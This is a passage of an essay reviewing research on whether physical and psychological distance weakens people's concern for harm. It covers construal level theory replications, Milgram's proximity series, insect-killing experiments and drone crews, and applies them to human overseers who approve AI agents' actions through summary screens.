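*Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, a post on Replication Index, a blog about the credibility of psychological research, argues that the correction's built-in assumptions pull estimates towards zero, so a result near zero is not by itself evidence of no effect. The blog is also critical of the theory, and earlier published *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022). Its point about the correction is a fair warning against relying on the reanalysis alone. But the multi-lab study found similar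 values using new data and a plan fixed in advance, so it did not need the correction.

Smaller replications had already cast doubt on CLT. In 2020, Calderon and three colleagues repeated earlier work on likelihood and failed to reproduce the original findings. In the multi-lab study *An Investigation of Abstract Construal on Impression Formation*, McCarthy and colleagues (2018) also failed to replicate a claim about how people form impressions of others.

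*Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory*, presented at a conference in Budapest in 2025, reports that 19 of 20 published CLT studies failed to replicate in samples 2.5 times as large as the originals. The 20 studies were picked at random, so the result can't be explained by replicators choosing easy targets. The average effect was below r = 0.10, or roughly a d of 0.2.

This is probably the most damaging result for CLT as a whole. Much of the literature studies the later consequences of distance, so a random sample probably includes effects on judgments and choices as well as on abstraction. The audit had 6,513 participants, or about 326 per study, which is too few to detect an effect of 0.08 reliably, so it doesn't prove that 19 effects are exactly zero. But effects that small would do little to help predict what an overseer will do.

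Trautmann (2019), in *Distance from a distance*, failed to replicate a finding that distances feel shorter to people who are thinking about somewhere remote. Students in the Dutch city of Tilburg guessed the price of a 2.2 km taxi ride, either in Tilburg or in Groningen, 270 km away. If the ride in Groningen felt shorter, they should have guessed a lower price for it. In two experiments, with 75 and 164 students, the guesses for Groningen were slightly higher, though not significantly.

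Trautmann objects that CLT provides no way to tell which changes to an experiment should matter. When a replication fails, a defender can always point to some difference in the procedure, and no one can use the theory to determine whether that difference is relevant. The theory's conflicting predictions about the clinic merge reflect the same vagueness.

### Judging wrongdoing from a distance

Eyal, Liberman and Trope found that people judge distant offences more harshly, which was one reason to think that remote overseers might be stricter. Researchers in three countries have since repeated parts of that work, and their results do not fit construal level theory (CLT) well.

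Gong and Medin found in three experiments that abstract thinkers judged offences more mildly, and in a fourth that they also admired good deeds less. Each experiment had between 32 and 46 students. Gong and Medin then repeated one of the original studies, in which people imagined offences happening tomorrow or a year later. Their 36 students judged the later offences more mildly, the reverse of the original result.

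In *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*, Žeželj and Jokić (2014) tried to resolve the conflict with four replications in Belgrade. Distance in time made no difference to how 116 students judged offences or how 84 students judged good deeds. It still made no difference when they combined their results on offences with the Israeli and American data, for a total of 210 people.

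Social distance did have the predicted effect. On a five-point scale of wrongness, 105 students rated acts 3.91 on average from another person's viewpoint and 3.47 from their own. But abstract thinking had the opposite of the predicted effect. Students who had explained why one should stay healthy judged offences more mildly than those who had explained how. The difference was in the same direction in the combined data from the three countries, with 163 people.

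If distance worked through abstraction, distance and abstraction should push judgments in the same direction. Here, social distance made people harsher and abstraction made them milder. The kind of abstraction that the health task produces is therefore unlikely to have caused the effect of social distance.

Gong and Medin, in *Commentary on Žeželj and Jokić (2014)*, call the effect of the how and why tasks fairly robust, since three research groups had found it. In the same exchange, Eyal, Liberman and Trope suggest an explanation that would reconcile this effect with the theory, which is that asking why someone did something wrong may bring excuses to mind. In their test with 83 students, those who considered why a person had committed an offence reported thinking more about the circumstances, and less about the moral value at stake, than those who considered how.

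The explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the results were known, and the test doesn't quite match the results it is meant to explain. Eyal and colleagues asked participants why the person had committed the offence. But in the experiments with the health task, people answered questions about their health before reading about the offences, so it isn't clear why they would have looked for excuses. When Žeželj and Jokić tried a similar test with good deeds, the differences in what people thought about were not statistically significant.

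For the practice manager, milder judgment under abstraction sounds like the feared drop in harm weight (w), but most of the stories are poor evidence for that because they describe acts that offend people without hurting anyone. One of Gong and Medin's experiments provides better evidence, with a story in which a girl leaves a party without calling for help, although her friend may be dying of alcohol poisoning. Students thinking abstractly were more lenient about the acts in that experiment too. But they were judging someone else's past conduct and had no benefit of their own to weigh against the danger.

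### Consequences for oversight

The multi-lab study tested only whether distance makes people think more abstractly. Its participants chose descriptions of ordinary activities such as painting a room. They did not weigh a harm against a benefit or decide whether to approve or stop anything. Still, if distance has little effect on abstraction, it can have only a limited effect on harm weight through abstraction. Suppose that having distant patients makes the manager's thinking 0.08 standard deviations more abstract, and that each standard deviation of abstraction lowers her harm weight by half a standard deviation, a figure invented for illustration. Distance would then lower her harm weight by 0.04 standard deviations, which would almost never change a decision.

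A terse screen could still affect how people weigh harm even when the patients are nearby, but none of these replications had people read summaries of an AI system's actions. Published CLT findings have replicated poorly, so the audit is a reason to demand direct evidence before believing that such summaries lower the weight people give to harm.

Calderon and colleagues ask how such tiny effects on abstraction could produce the large effects on judgment and behaviour in the older literature. The effects on judgment and behaviour may also be exaggerated, as the audit suggests. Or distance may sometimes change behaviour through the direct link, which these results don't test.

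## Experiments on harming and protecting people at a distance

Even if distance rarely makes people think more abstractly, abstract thinking could still lead them to give less weight to harm, and distance could still reduce that weight directly. Researchers have tested both ideas in experiments where participants had someone to protect or something to kill.

### Safety in airports, oil rigs and hospitals

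The research closest to an overseer's job is *Out of sight, out of mind* (Affinito, Hofmann and Keeney, 2024), which reports six studies, most of them with people in risky industries. The research was partly inspired by the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, when an oil rig exploded and killed 11 workers. Investigators concluded that people hundreds of miles away had made many of the key safety decisions. Hofmann served on a commission that examined the disaster, according to *Out of sight, out of mind* (2026), an article from UNC Kenan-Flagler, the business school where he teaches.

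Disasters can't show that distance was to blame, because remote managers also make many decisions that turn out well, and nobody investigates those. Affinito and colleagues proposed a testable hypothesis that employees who think abstractly about the place where work happens see less potential for harm there, and therefore feel less of an ethical obligation to take precautions.

In the first study, workers at 10 US airports answered a survey by writing about how they promote safety. Those who described their jobs in broad, conceptual terms saw less potential for harm and were less inclined to treat safety as an obligation. Differences between their jobs could explain this pattern, since someone who loads bags beside a running engine has more concrete things to write about than a colleague at a desk and also faces more danger.

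The next two studies were experiments, which avoid that problem. Offshore drilling employees saw either close-up photographs of workstations or aerial shots of whole rigs, and answered a question about either how or why they make safety a priority. Health care workers saw either single hospital rooms or a hospital from above, and learned that the hospital was either nearby or in Miami. In both experiments, participants whom the researchers had prompted to think abstractly perceived less harm and felt less obliged to act on it.

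In a preregistered experiment, nurses imagined overseeing a hospital and divided resources between reducing risk and other uses. Those who imagined a distant hospital gave less to reducing risk than those who imagined one close to home. UNC Kenan-Flagler reports the direction of this difference but not its size, so it is unclear whether the difference is large enough to be dangerous.

The rig and hospital experiments each changed two things at once, so neither can show which one mattered. The photographs differed in content as well as scale. A close-up of a workstation can show a wet floor or a loose cable that isn't visible in an aerial photograph. The "how" and "why" questions have a similar flaw. A driller who explains how he keeps people safe will probably mention harnesses and suspended loads, and every precaution brings a danger to mind. If he explains why, he may write that everyone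 should get home to their families, which mentions people but no dangers. The drillers who answered "why" may have rated harm lower simply because they hadn't been listing hazards beforehand.

This confusion of abstraction with missing detail is a serious problem for testing construal-level theory (CLT). It matters less for designing an approval screen, because real summaries also leave out hazards. But the right remedy still depends on the cause. If missing hazards caused the effect, listing them should fix it, whether or not the overseer still thinks abstractly.

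The results also suggest that remote overseers may underestimate harm, whereas people usually fear that they will care too little about it. Affinito and colleagues propose that distance leads people to see less harm, which then weakens their sense of obligation. In the clinic example, that is an error in the practice manager's beliefs (p or c), not a low harm weight (w). Lermer and colleagues' finding that concrete thinkers give higher estimates of risk fits this account. However, Affinito and colleagues measured perceived harm without manipulating it separately, so their studies don't establish that seeing less harm caused the weaker sense of obligation.

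The nurse experiment is the most informative because nurses had to choose between competing uses of resources. All of those uses were distant in the distant hospital, so simple indifference to faraway people should have made nurses care less about all of them. The shift away from safety in particular suggests that distance reduced the weight nurses gave to possible harms more than the weight they gave to the alternatives, much as CLT predicts if people treat harms as the cons of a plan.

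Factors other than psychological distance could also explain a preference for nearby hospitals. A nurse might assume that a hospital in another region has its own safety staff, know from experience what goes wrong in the hospitals near her, or have relatives who are patients there. The resources were also imaginary, so a careless allocation harmed no one.

It is also unclear how the hospital's distance could have had its effect by making people think more abstractly. In the multi-lab replication, spatial distance barely changed how abstractly people described everyday actions. Both results could be right, since being responsible for a hospital is very different from an everyday action like locking a door. But all six studies come from the same three researchers, in a literature with a poor record of replication. Having another team repeat the nurse experiment, with the same stated injury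 rate for both hospitals, would be more useful than another study of attitudes.

Some evidence on abstract thinking points the other way, such as the more cautious choices in Zang and colleagues' workplace scenario. PsyPost's *Abstract thinking increases focus on harm and fairness when it comes to morality* describes an experiment in which people did a task that encouraged abstract or concrete thinking, then completed a questionnaire about their moral values. Abstract thinking strengthened concern for harm and fairness, which the questionnaire measures separately from loyalty, authority and purity.

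These findings don't flatly contradict those of Affinito and colleagues. Someone can firmly believe that harming people is wrong and still not notice that a particular plan will harm people. A practice manager like that would score well on the questionnaire but approve the merge.

Hofmann also describes a former offshore driller who had moved to a remote monitoring job and said it was easy to "forget what it's like to be out there". He presumably still knew what a blowout was and roughly how often one happens, so his feeling of danger had probably faded rather than his estimate of it. That would be closer to a fall in w. This is one man's recollection, but it describes a change that the experiments on abstraction don't isolate.

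### A victim in the next room

The best-known evidence for the direct link dates from the early 1960s. Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, told participants to give a man an electric shock each time he made a mistake in a memory test, and to raise the voltage with each mistake. The man was an actor and received no shocks. If participants hesitated, an experimenter told them to continue. Milgram counted how many reached the maximum of 450 volts.

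In four versions of the experiment, each with 40 men, he brought the victim progressively closer:

| Position of the victim | What the participant perceived | Continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|---|
| Next room | Pounding on the wall late in the session | 65% |
| Next room | Protests and screams through the wall | 62.5% |
| Same room | The victim's voice and visible suffering | 40% |
| Same room, touching | All of this, while forcing his hand onto a shock plate | 30% |

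The victim never moved more than a few metres, so the series provides little evidence on whether an overseer should worry about being on another continent. It does suggest that information and presence have different effects. Participants learned a good deal about what they were doing from screams through a wall, yet their obedience hardly changed. It dropped more when the victim was in the room.

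Each version had 40 men, so the size of each step is uncertain. The total fall of 35 percentage points has a 95% interval of roughly 15 to 55 points, and the fall from hearing the victim to sitting near him has an interval of about 1 to 44 points. The last version also changed the act itself, because pressing a man's hand onto a plate takes effort and can't be mistaken for operating a machine.

Later work qualifies this result. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 participants. They found that the closeness and directness of contact between participant and victim helped to predict obedience, as did the participant's distance from the experimenter. When the experimenter left the room and gave orders by telephone, only about a fifth of participants continued to the end. In ordinary organisations, both distances often make obedience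 more likely, since an overseer's manager may work nearby while the people affected are out of sight.

*Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2020) raises a more serious problem. It analyses an unpublished study in which Milgram's assistant compared participants who fully believed that the shocks were painful with those who had doubts. In 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, the believers stopped at a lower voltage on average. If a victim's pain is easier to doubt when he is behind a wall than when he is writhing a few feet away, proximity may have worked partly by convincing people that the harm was real, which would be a change in p. A participant who thinks that the shocks are probably fake can give the victim's pain full weight and still press the switch.

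### Ladybugs on a conveyor belt

Abraham Rutchick and colleagues made the harm obvious so that participants would believe it was real. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* describes their experiment, in which 317 university students watched a research assistant demonstrate a machine that appeared to grind up ladybugs on a conveyor belt. Each student then received ten ladybugs in clear capsules and was told to kill at least two, but could kill all ten. The machine was fake, and no insects died.

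Some students sat two feet from the machine. Others were in a different room and saw and heard it over a video link. Half of these remote students believed the machine was in the same building, and the other half believed it was in a laboratory across the country. Students in the same room as the machine killed fewer ladybugs than the remote students. Remote students who believed the machine was across the country did not kill significantly more than those who believed it was in the same building.

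This experiment is closer to a test of harm weight than Milgram's series. Everyone had watched the demonstration, so the remote students had no obvious reason to think the harm was less likely. Nobody ordered them to go beyond two. A ladybug can't plead or stare back, so a watching victim is unlikely to explain the difference. But a researcher's presence might explain it if students in the same room as the machine felt more closely observed.

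The comparison between the building and the far laboratory could have missed a modest effect of distance in miles. If the three groups were about equal in size, each had around 100 students, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations but not a much smaller one. The result does rule out the idea that killing gets steadily and steeply easier with every mile.

The remote students could see and hear the machine at work, and they still killed more. A live video link therefore did not reproduce the effect of being in the room. (How far any of this carries over to people is another matter, since most of the students had presumably killed an insect before.)

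Other insect experiments changed how people thought about the victims without changing distance. In *The Role of Target “Humanness” on Killing*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Alberta, Webber (2014) gave human qualities to the insects that some participants encountered. Participants who encountered these insects were less willing to volunteer to kill them in the first study and killed fewer in the next two. The extent to which people could morally justify the killing partly explained the differences. Webber also discusses inconsistencies among his studies, so the individual results deserve less confidence than the overall pattern.

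Webber describes a 1975 experiment by Bandura, Underwood and Fromson in which participants believed they were using shocks to punish a group of people. Beforehand, they overheard researchers describe the group as either perceptive and understanding or an animalistic, rotten bunch. Although all participants were equally far from the people they were punishing, those who heard the insulting description gave much stronger shocks, especially when they shared responsibility for the punishment with others.

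Physical closeness to a victim doesn't guarantee care. Webber cites a 2005 study of US prison staff, in which guards who carried out executions showed more moral disengagement than guards who had no contact with condemned inmates. Guards whose job includes executions may need to disengage because they are so close to the people they kill. An hour-long experiment can't show whether people adapt in this way.

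### Blurred faces

In *Artificial Intelligence can facilitate selfish decisions by altering the appearance of interaction partners*, Köbis, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2023) tested whether people treat someone worse when a digital filter blurs that person's face. The partner's location played no part in the experiments. Participants played a dictator game, in which one person splits $2 with a partner who has no say, and a "charity game", in which they split $2 between a partner and the World Food Programme. Some of the decisions, picked at random, led to real payments.

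About 200 people took part in each of three experiments. In the first, each participant saw photographs of their partners that were either all clear or all coarsely pixelated. In the second, each participant saw a mixture of clear and blurred photographs. In the third, participants talked with a partner on a 30-second video call before each decision, and in some calls a filter blurred the partner's face.

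| Experiment | Gift to a blurred partner (dictator game) | Gift to charity when the partner was blurred |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, all clear or all blurred | 14 cents less | No significant difference |
| Photographs, mixed | 29 cents less | 20 cents more |
| Video calls, mixed | 17 cents less | 23 cents less |

Köbis and colleagues pooled the experiments and estimate that blurring increased selfishness by about 15%. The dictator game has a big advantage over the hospital studies as a test of harm weight, because participants know that their partner loses exactly what they keep. A blurred face can't make that loss seem smaller or less likely, so it has to work by changing how much the loss counts.

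The first experiment is the most trustworthy of the three because its participants saw only one kind of photograph. People who see both clear and blurred faces can easily guess what the researchers are studying, which may be why the second experiment found an effect twice as large. Even an effect of 14 cents out of $2 is not negligible, but it would change only a decision that was already close.

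The charity game matters for oversight even though its results are confusing. Blurring the partner should lead participants to give the partner less weight and send more money to charity. It increased donations in only one experiment, and it reduced them in the video calls. Köbis and colleagues suggest a live conversation may make even a blurred partner matter more than an anonymous charity, but they admit they have no convincing explanation.

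The two games correspond to two kinds of overseer. A user who approves an agent's shortcut to save herself an evening's work is like the dictator, because she gains and someone else may lose. A safety officer who weighs one group's interests against another's is closer to the participant in the charity game. The evidence that hiding a face makes people less considerate is consistent only for the dictator game. The practice manager, with her conflicting roles, falls between the two overseers.

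These games also differ from most approval screens, which have no face to hide. A blurred face is conspicuous and might remind people that somebody has hidden something.

*Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) reports on research that fits the general pattern. People who felt physically closer to a potential victim were less willing to sacrifice that person for the greater good. As with Brustman and Horton's lifeboat case, the result doesn't show that people underweight the distant victim.

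### One victim with a name

Psychologists have studied extensively whether people do more for victims they can identify, and the evidence that they do has held up poorly. This weakens the case for showing overseers a name and a photograph, a simple fix that the experiments on blurred faces might suggest.

In the most famous experiment, the first study in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006), an experimenter paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 to fill out a survey, and gave them a letter inviting them to donate some of it to Save the Children. One version of the letter described hunger in Africa with statistics, and the other had a picture and short description of a little girl. People who got the letter about the girl gave an average of $2.83, compared with $1.17 for those who got the statistics.

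Other participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. They gave $1.36 when shown the girl and $1.26 when shown the statistics. The lesson made people less generous to the girl and hardly more generous to the victims described by statistics. In later studies, Small and colleagues got similar results by printing statistics beside the girl's story or by putting people in a calculating frame of mind. If these results were reliable, showing an overseer an error rate alongside a patient's face could weaken the overseer's response to the patient.

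Small and colleagues note that the difference shows only that people gave inconsistently. There is no correct amount to give to charity, so the experiment can't show whether they gave too much to the girl or too little to the victims described by statistics.

A picture and a life story also give donors information that a statistic doesn't. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, removed this difference. Participants who had kept some money could share it with others who had lost theirs, and knew the recipient only by a number. They gave more when the recipient's number had already been drawn than when it was about to be drawn. In a second experiment, people asked to donate towards a house for a needy family gave more when the letter said the charity had already selected the family than when it said the charity would do so later, although neither letter identified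 the family.

Similarly, the practice manager could know only that about 20 merges will go wrong, or she could also know which ones (numbers 112, 340 and so on). The expected harm is the same in both cases, so if knowing which ones made her more cautious, she would be giving the same harm a different weight. Most approvals are given without knowing which cases will go wrong, because nobody can yet tell who the victims will be.

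But identifying a victim increases helping much less on average than the early experiments suggested. A 2016 meta-analysis of 41 effects found a correlation of only 0.05, so identifying the victim accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in helping. The three studies with the greatest statistical power found effects close to zero. In one of them, with 12,802 participants, the correlation was 0.004.

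Maier and colleagues, who also reanalysed the literature on psychological distance, applied the same kind of correction for publication bias here and got an estimate of 0.002. Replication Index's objection that this method pulls estimates towards zero applies here too, but the largest studies found results close to zero even without correction.

Direct attempts to repeat the classic findings have also failed. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records that Maier and colleagues found no support for the effect when they repeated the Save the Children research. Identifying the victim explained about 6% of the variation in donations in the original study but essentially none in the replication, where the upper bound of the interval was 0.3%. However, the donations in the replication were hypothetical, and people may respond differently when they have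 five real dollars to give.

Another team repeated a 2005 experiment by Kogut and Ritov about sick children who needed an expensive drug. The original, with 120 participants, found that people were most willing to give when they read about a single child with a name, an age and a picture. In the repeat, with 1,835 American participants, neither identifying the children nor describing one instead of eight made a detectable difference to how much people said they would give, or to how much sympathy or distress they reported. The donations were hypothetical in both experiments.

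Across three donation studies, greater psychological distance reduced people's willingness to help unidentified victims but not identified ones. This finding is uncertain, because a difference between two effects is harder to measure than either effect alone, and the larger experiments have not found the effect of identification that it builds on. If it is correct, it would be worrying, because most overseers deal with unidentified victims.

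Donations are also an imperfect model for approvals. Appeals about one victim have usually raised more money than statistics, but studies of support for public policies have found that statistics are more persuasive. A decision on 4,000 records is arguably more like a policy decision than a donation.

### Contact and miles

These experiments changed different things, and only some of them isolate the weight that people give to harm:

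| Evidence | Link it bears on | Route to a bad approval that it best fits |
|---|---|---|
| Airport survey, rig and hospital experiments | Second link, mixed with missing detail and, for the hospital, distance | Thinks the harm unlikely, or the screen omits it |
| Nurses' allocations | Effect of distance, mechanism unclear | Thinks the harm unlikely, or gives it too little weight |
| Milgram's proximity series | Direct link | Gives harm too little weight, perhaps with some disbelief |
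| Ladybugs | Direct link | Gives harm too little weight |
| Blurred faces | Direct link, through social distance | Gives harm too little weight |
| Identified victims | Closest to the direct link | Gives harm too little weight, but the effect is near zero |

None of the experiments deals with an overseer who doesn't look, because participants had no choice about whether they were exposed to the photographs, screams or insects.

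The evidence that people treat a victim worse when they lack sensory contact is stronger than the evidence that geographic distance matters. Moving Milgram's victim into the participant's room changed behaviour more than letting participants hear him through the wall. The ladybug experiment found a difference between being in the room and using a video link, but no clear difference between a nearby machine and one across the country. The nurse experiment is an exception, because participants only imagined contact with either hospital and still protected the distant one less. That result could reflect their beliefs about the two hospitals, however, an explanation that fits the other experiments less well.

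These experiments don't separate the different parts of "contact". A person in the same room as a victim sees and hears more, may have to use force, and may feel observed. The weak results for names and pictures suggest that adding a personal detail to a written appeal does not have the same effect as meeting someone. The experiment with blurred photographs is a partial exception, because people dividing money with someone gave more when that person's photograph was clear.

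If contact matters rather than physical distance, moving the practice manager overseas would change little, because the approval screen gives her no contact with the patients either way. Most overseers of AI agents, including those who work a few doors from the people affected, would already be in a similar position to Milgram's participants when the learner was in the next room. That wouldn't establish that they give harm too little weight, because the experiments compare people with and without contact, and neither group necessarily weighs harm properly.

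## Drone operation: distant crews with detailed views

Military drone crews can be thousands of miles from their victims and still see them in detail. A crew in Nevada can kill a man in Afghanistan and then watch his family receive the body. These crews should find killing easy if physical distance weakens concern for victims, but harder than their distance suggests if seeing them in detail matters more.

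Early writers on the subject mostly expected killing to become easy. In *The cubicle warrior* (2010), Lambèr Royakkers and Rinie van Est argued that the system around a remote operator conditions him to dehumanise the enemy, which leaves him morally disengaged from what he does. They thought three developments might make this worse: editing what the operator sees ("photo shopping the war"), building moral judgments into the technology, and speeding up decisions. They concluded that it would no longer be reasonable to hold operators responsible for their decisions. (Editing the picture also had a humane motive, since abstract images might spare operators some stress.)

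In the same year, Philip Alston, then the UN's investigator of extrajudicial killings, warned that crews who work entirely through screens might develop a "Playstation" mentality. Peter Lee argues in *The Distance Paradox* that such critics had little first-hand research to draw on, and so didn't appreciate how sharp the images were or how absorbing the work was.

### Mental health of US crews

Surveys of drone crews' mental health provide a rough test of whether crews kill as if playing a game, since people who do should suffer little from it. *Psychological Dimensions of Drone Warfare* (Hijazi, Ferguson and colleagues, 2017) reviews the early US Air Force research. *Psychiatric News* (2013) describes one of the larger studies, in which Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared all 709 drone pilots who served between 2003 and 2011 with 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft.

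| Measure | Drone crews | Comparison groups |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms that would meet the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), from surveys | 4–5% | 2% of non-combatant airmen; 4–18% of soldiers back from combat |
| Clinically significant distress, from surveys | About 20% | 11% of non-combatant airmen |
| Mental health diagnoses, from medical records | About 1 in 12 pilots | No significant difference from pilots of crewed aircraft; lower than the Air Force overall |

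Drone crews do experience distress, but comparing their rates with those of crewed-aircraft pilots can't show how the screen affects it. Pilots of crewed aircraft risk being shot down but seldom see the people they bomb up close, while drone pilots are physically safe and see much more. If danger and seeing victims both cause distress, the two groups could have similar rates for different reasons.

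The medical records probably miss many cases. Only 1% of drone operators had PTSD in their records, compared with the 4–5% who reported enough symptoms in surveys. Pilots have a strong reason to stay silent, because a diagnosis grounds them until they have recovered and received a waiver. For *A Playstation Mentality to Killing*, Molenkamp, Weerdesteijn and Smeulers (2025) interviewed 11 people with insight into drone pilots' work. The interviewees suggested that distance from the battlefield makes others more likely to stigmatise a pilot's problems, which would give pilots another reason to stay silent.

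Some writers have overcorrected by overstating how common PTSD is among drone operators. In *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026) state that PTSD is at least as common among drone operators as among some combat troops. But the main figure they cite for US Army drone operators is 8.2% within 24 months, compared with 10–18% for deployed combat troops.

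It is also unclear how much of the distress comes from killing. In two of the surveys that Hijazi and colleagues reviewed, most crew members blamed long hours, rotating shifts, boredom, understaffing, and difficulty combining the job with family life. Crews did not rate killing civilians or watching death and destruction as main causes. Overworked people in jobs that harm nobody might give similar answers.

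*A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel* (Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues, 2026), a newer analysis from the US Air Force School of Aerospace Medicine, uses a survey of about 370 people who work with remotely piloted aircraft. The survey measured how often each person had been exposed to 16 kinds of combat event through the screen. It also measured moral injury, which is lasting distress from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's moral beliefs. Events that involved non-combatants, or that gave people a sense of responsibility, had especially strong links with moral injury. Exposure to combat events mattered about twice as much as support from colleagues and leaders.

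The analysis can't establish that these events caused the injury. People who are already troubled may feel more responsible for what they saw, and the people most hurt by the work may have left. The questionnaire also partly measures whether people have witnessed things they consider wrong, so some link with harm to non-combatants is almost guaranteed. Still, the results fit poorly with the cubicle-warrior prediction, because operators who saw only dots on a screen would have little reason to be troubled by who the dots represented.

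### Weeks of watching one man

Between 2016 and 2018, Lee interviewed 90 members of the British Reaper drone community and observed two squadrons at work, in Nevada and Lincolnshire. One pilot described watching a target for weeks, until the crew knew when he ate, when he drove to the mosque, and how he played with his children. After the strike, the crew stayed overhead and saw his wife and children react when someone brought them the body. The crew of a conventional aircraft often can't stay long enough to see this.

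These first-hand accounts support Coeckelbergh's argument that drone cameras can reduce moral distance. But the same kind of view affected people very differently. Most crew members told Lee that the work affected them to some degree but that they could bear it. Two had become unable to kill a person, even when the strike was lawful and authorised. One of them had faced two men whom a single missile could not hit together, and wondered what right he had to choose which would live. Another crew member, who was very experienced, described being "absolutely cold" during a strike, with his heart rate barely changing.

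French crews do the same work from closer by, since France bases them in the region where they fight. Jeangène Vilmer interviewed some of them in 2020 for *Not so remote drone warfare* (2021). A former fighter pilot told him that he felt the weight of responsibility much more with a drone than he had in a jet. A jet pilot bombs a target that someone else chose and leaves, while a drone crew searches an area, decides who is an enemy, follows him, kills him and counts the dead.

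The practice manager is more like the jet pilot in this respect, because the AI agent has already chosen the records and she only gives final approval. If much of the sense of responsibility comes from choosing the target, a more detailed approval screen might not make her feel the same responsibility.

Crews can also control how much they see, so a detailed display doesn't guarantee that anyone looks closely. A French image operator said they zoom out to protect themselves when a scene is too difficult, and commanding officers are expected to do it if the operator doesn't. Before France armed its drones at the end of 2019, crews watched helicopters shoot people with bullets. Arming the drones made the work easier in one way, because the smoke from a bomb hides most of what it does.

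French drone crews of four share one cockpit. Their commander told Jeangène Vilmer that if one member slips into "videogame mode", another can remind him that the figures on the screen are women and children. The safeguard is plausible, but the commander was describing how it should work rather than reporting a test of it.

Jeangène Vilmer wrote to rebut critics of drones, and the French drone crew members he quotes from 2020 all belonged to one wing, so they may not be typical. He argues that physical closeness is a poor barrier to killing, since people committed many of the worst recent atrocities at close range, such as the machete killings in Rwanda. This is a good objection to the claim that closeness prevents killing, but a weaker one to the claim that closeness makes killing harder on average, because hatred, orders and fear can overcome a real barrier.

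### Ukrainian operators near the front

Drone operators in Ukraine often work within a few kilometres of the front, and the other side hunts them. Skorokhod, Zlobina and Kudelia (2026), in *UAV Operators’ Return to Civilian Life*, interviewed 39 Ukrainian veterans, 32 of whom had flown strike missions, for Veteran Hub, a support organisation. Most of the veterans said that working through a screen did not make combat feel less real, although the researchers had expected that it might. One veteran said this was because his crew shared a radio channel with the infantry, so they heard the screams and the news of deaths.

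Most of the operators did not describe strikes as traumatic. Some felt joy or an adrenaline rush, partly because a dead enemy soldier could no longer kill their comrades, while others felt only that they had done their job. Veterans who had flown many strikes often said their feelings had faded with time. Many found it harder to watch comrades in danger and be unable to help, especially on unarmed reconnaissance flights.

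The cubicle-warrior prediction fits some of these veterans better than others. One said he kept his sanity only by treating what he saw as unreal, and that each death was "just another tick in a report". Another stopped seeing enemy soldiers as people like himself. A third said killing with a drone was easier than with a rifle, when "you see the person, you're shaking". So distance helped some operators cope, even though screens did not generally make the war feel unreal.

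Although their accounts seem to conflict, the man who compared drones with rifles and the French pilot who felt more responsible with a drone than in a jet could both be right. A drone operator usually sees more of his victim than a jet pilot does, but has less direct contact than a rifleman. This ordering fits the experiments in which contact mattered more than distance. But riflemen are also in immediate danger, which is another reason they might shake.

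The veterans' accounts of civilians most resemble the decisions an overseer makes. Commanders generally prohibited strikes when civilians were in the target area. One veteran described enemy soldiers who occupied a building while civilians sheltered in its basement. His unit could have dropped munitions on it from a drone but did not. Other strikes went ahead although civilians were present. One veteran explained that "the brigade's mission is to protect its infantry", and some argued that civilians who had not evacuated had accepted the risk.

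In these cases the operators were close to the soldiers who stood to benefit, and might have been talking to them on the radio a minute earlier. A rich connection to the battlefield can therefore lead operators to give civilian harm less relative weight, because it brings the soldiers closer too. Someone who oversees an AI is in a similar position if they hear daily from impatient colleagues but never from the people an error would hurt.

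These interviews are weak evidence about how common trauma is. Everyone in the sample had volunteered for the army and agreed to be interviewed. The interviewers avoided detailed questions about combat losses and potentially traumatic experiences, for good ethical reasons. These veterans were also defending their own country, which probably made the strikes easier to justify than strikes in a distant war.

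### Feeling harm and weighing it

This evidence shows that many crews are distressed by the harm they do. But they usually report this distress after seeing the result, so their reports don't show that they gave the harm enough weight before they fired.

One crew member might give the risk to a child full weight, decide that the strike is still justified, and grieve when the child dies. Another might barely consider the child beforehand and be horrified to see the body. Both would report distress in a survey, but only the second would have given the harm too little weight. A third might weigh everything properly and feel nothing, because he has been doing the job for five years.

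Lee describes a mission intelligence coordinator, Jamie, whose first strike hit a Taliban vehicle carrying explosives and also killed several civilians. He watched people remove the bodies and called it "an awful nightmare". His reaction is clear evidence that the deaths mattered to him, but we can't tell from it whether the crew had underestimated the chance of killing civilians, had known the risk and discounted it, or had made a reasonable decision that turned out terribly.

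Distress doesn't always make crews more cautious. Another British crew member told Lee that the strikes that cause problems are the ones that don't happen, perhaps because civilians are nearby. The crew then has to leave an enemy who may go on to kill people. Someone who feels harm intensely might therefore want to fire more often, depending on whose suffering he has been watching.

Crews' decisions are better evidence than their feelings. Lee reports that a crew might fire only once for every five or six times that the pilot starts seeking authorisation or receives a call for a possible strike. This ratio doesn't reflect the crew's caution alone, because the rules of engagement, senior officers and other units watching live also influence the outcome. It also doesn't show how many of the strikes that went ahead should have been refused.

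No study has randomly assigned drone crews to different displays, so we don't know whether the same crews would approve more strikes if they saw icons instead of video. Researchers could test this in a simulator by giving every crew the same facts about who was present and how likely civilian deaths were, and varying only the display. Observational studies can't replace such a test, because air forces select their crews, people who can't bear the work tend to leave, and those who remain decide whether to talk. The experiment with the ladybug-grinding machine used random assignment and found that a live video link did not make remote participants as restrained as people in the same room.

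### Interfaces as moral buffers

Evidence from crews who watch a man for weeks is also a poor guide to how overseers behave when they see only a name or a symbol. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, raised this concern about highly autonomous weapons, which don't need constant human supervision, in her 2004 paper *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design*.

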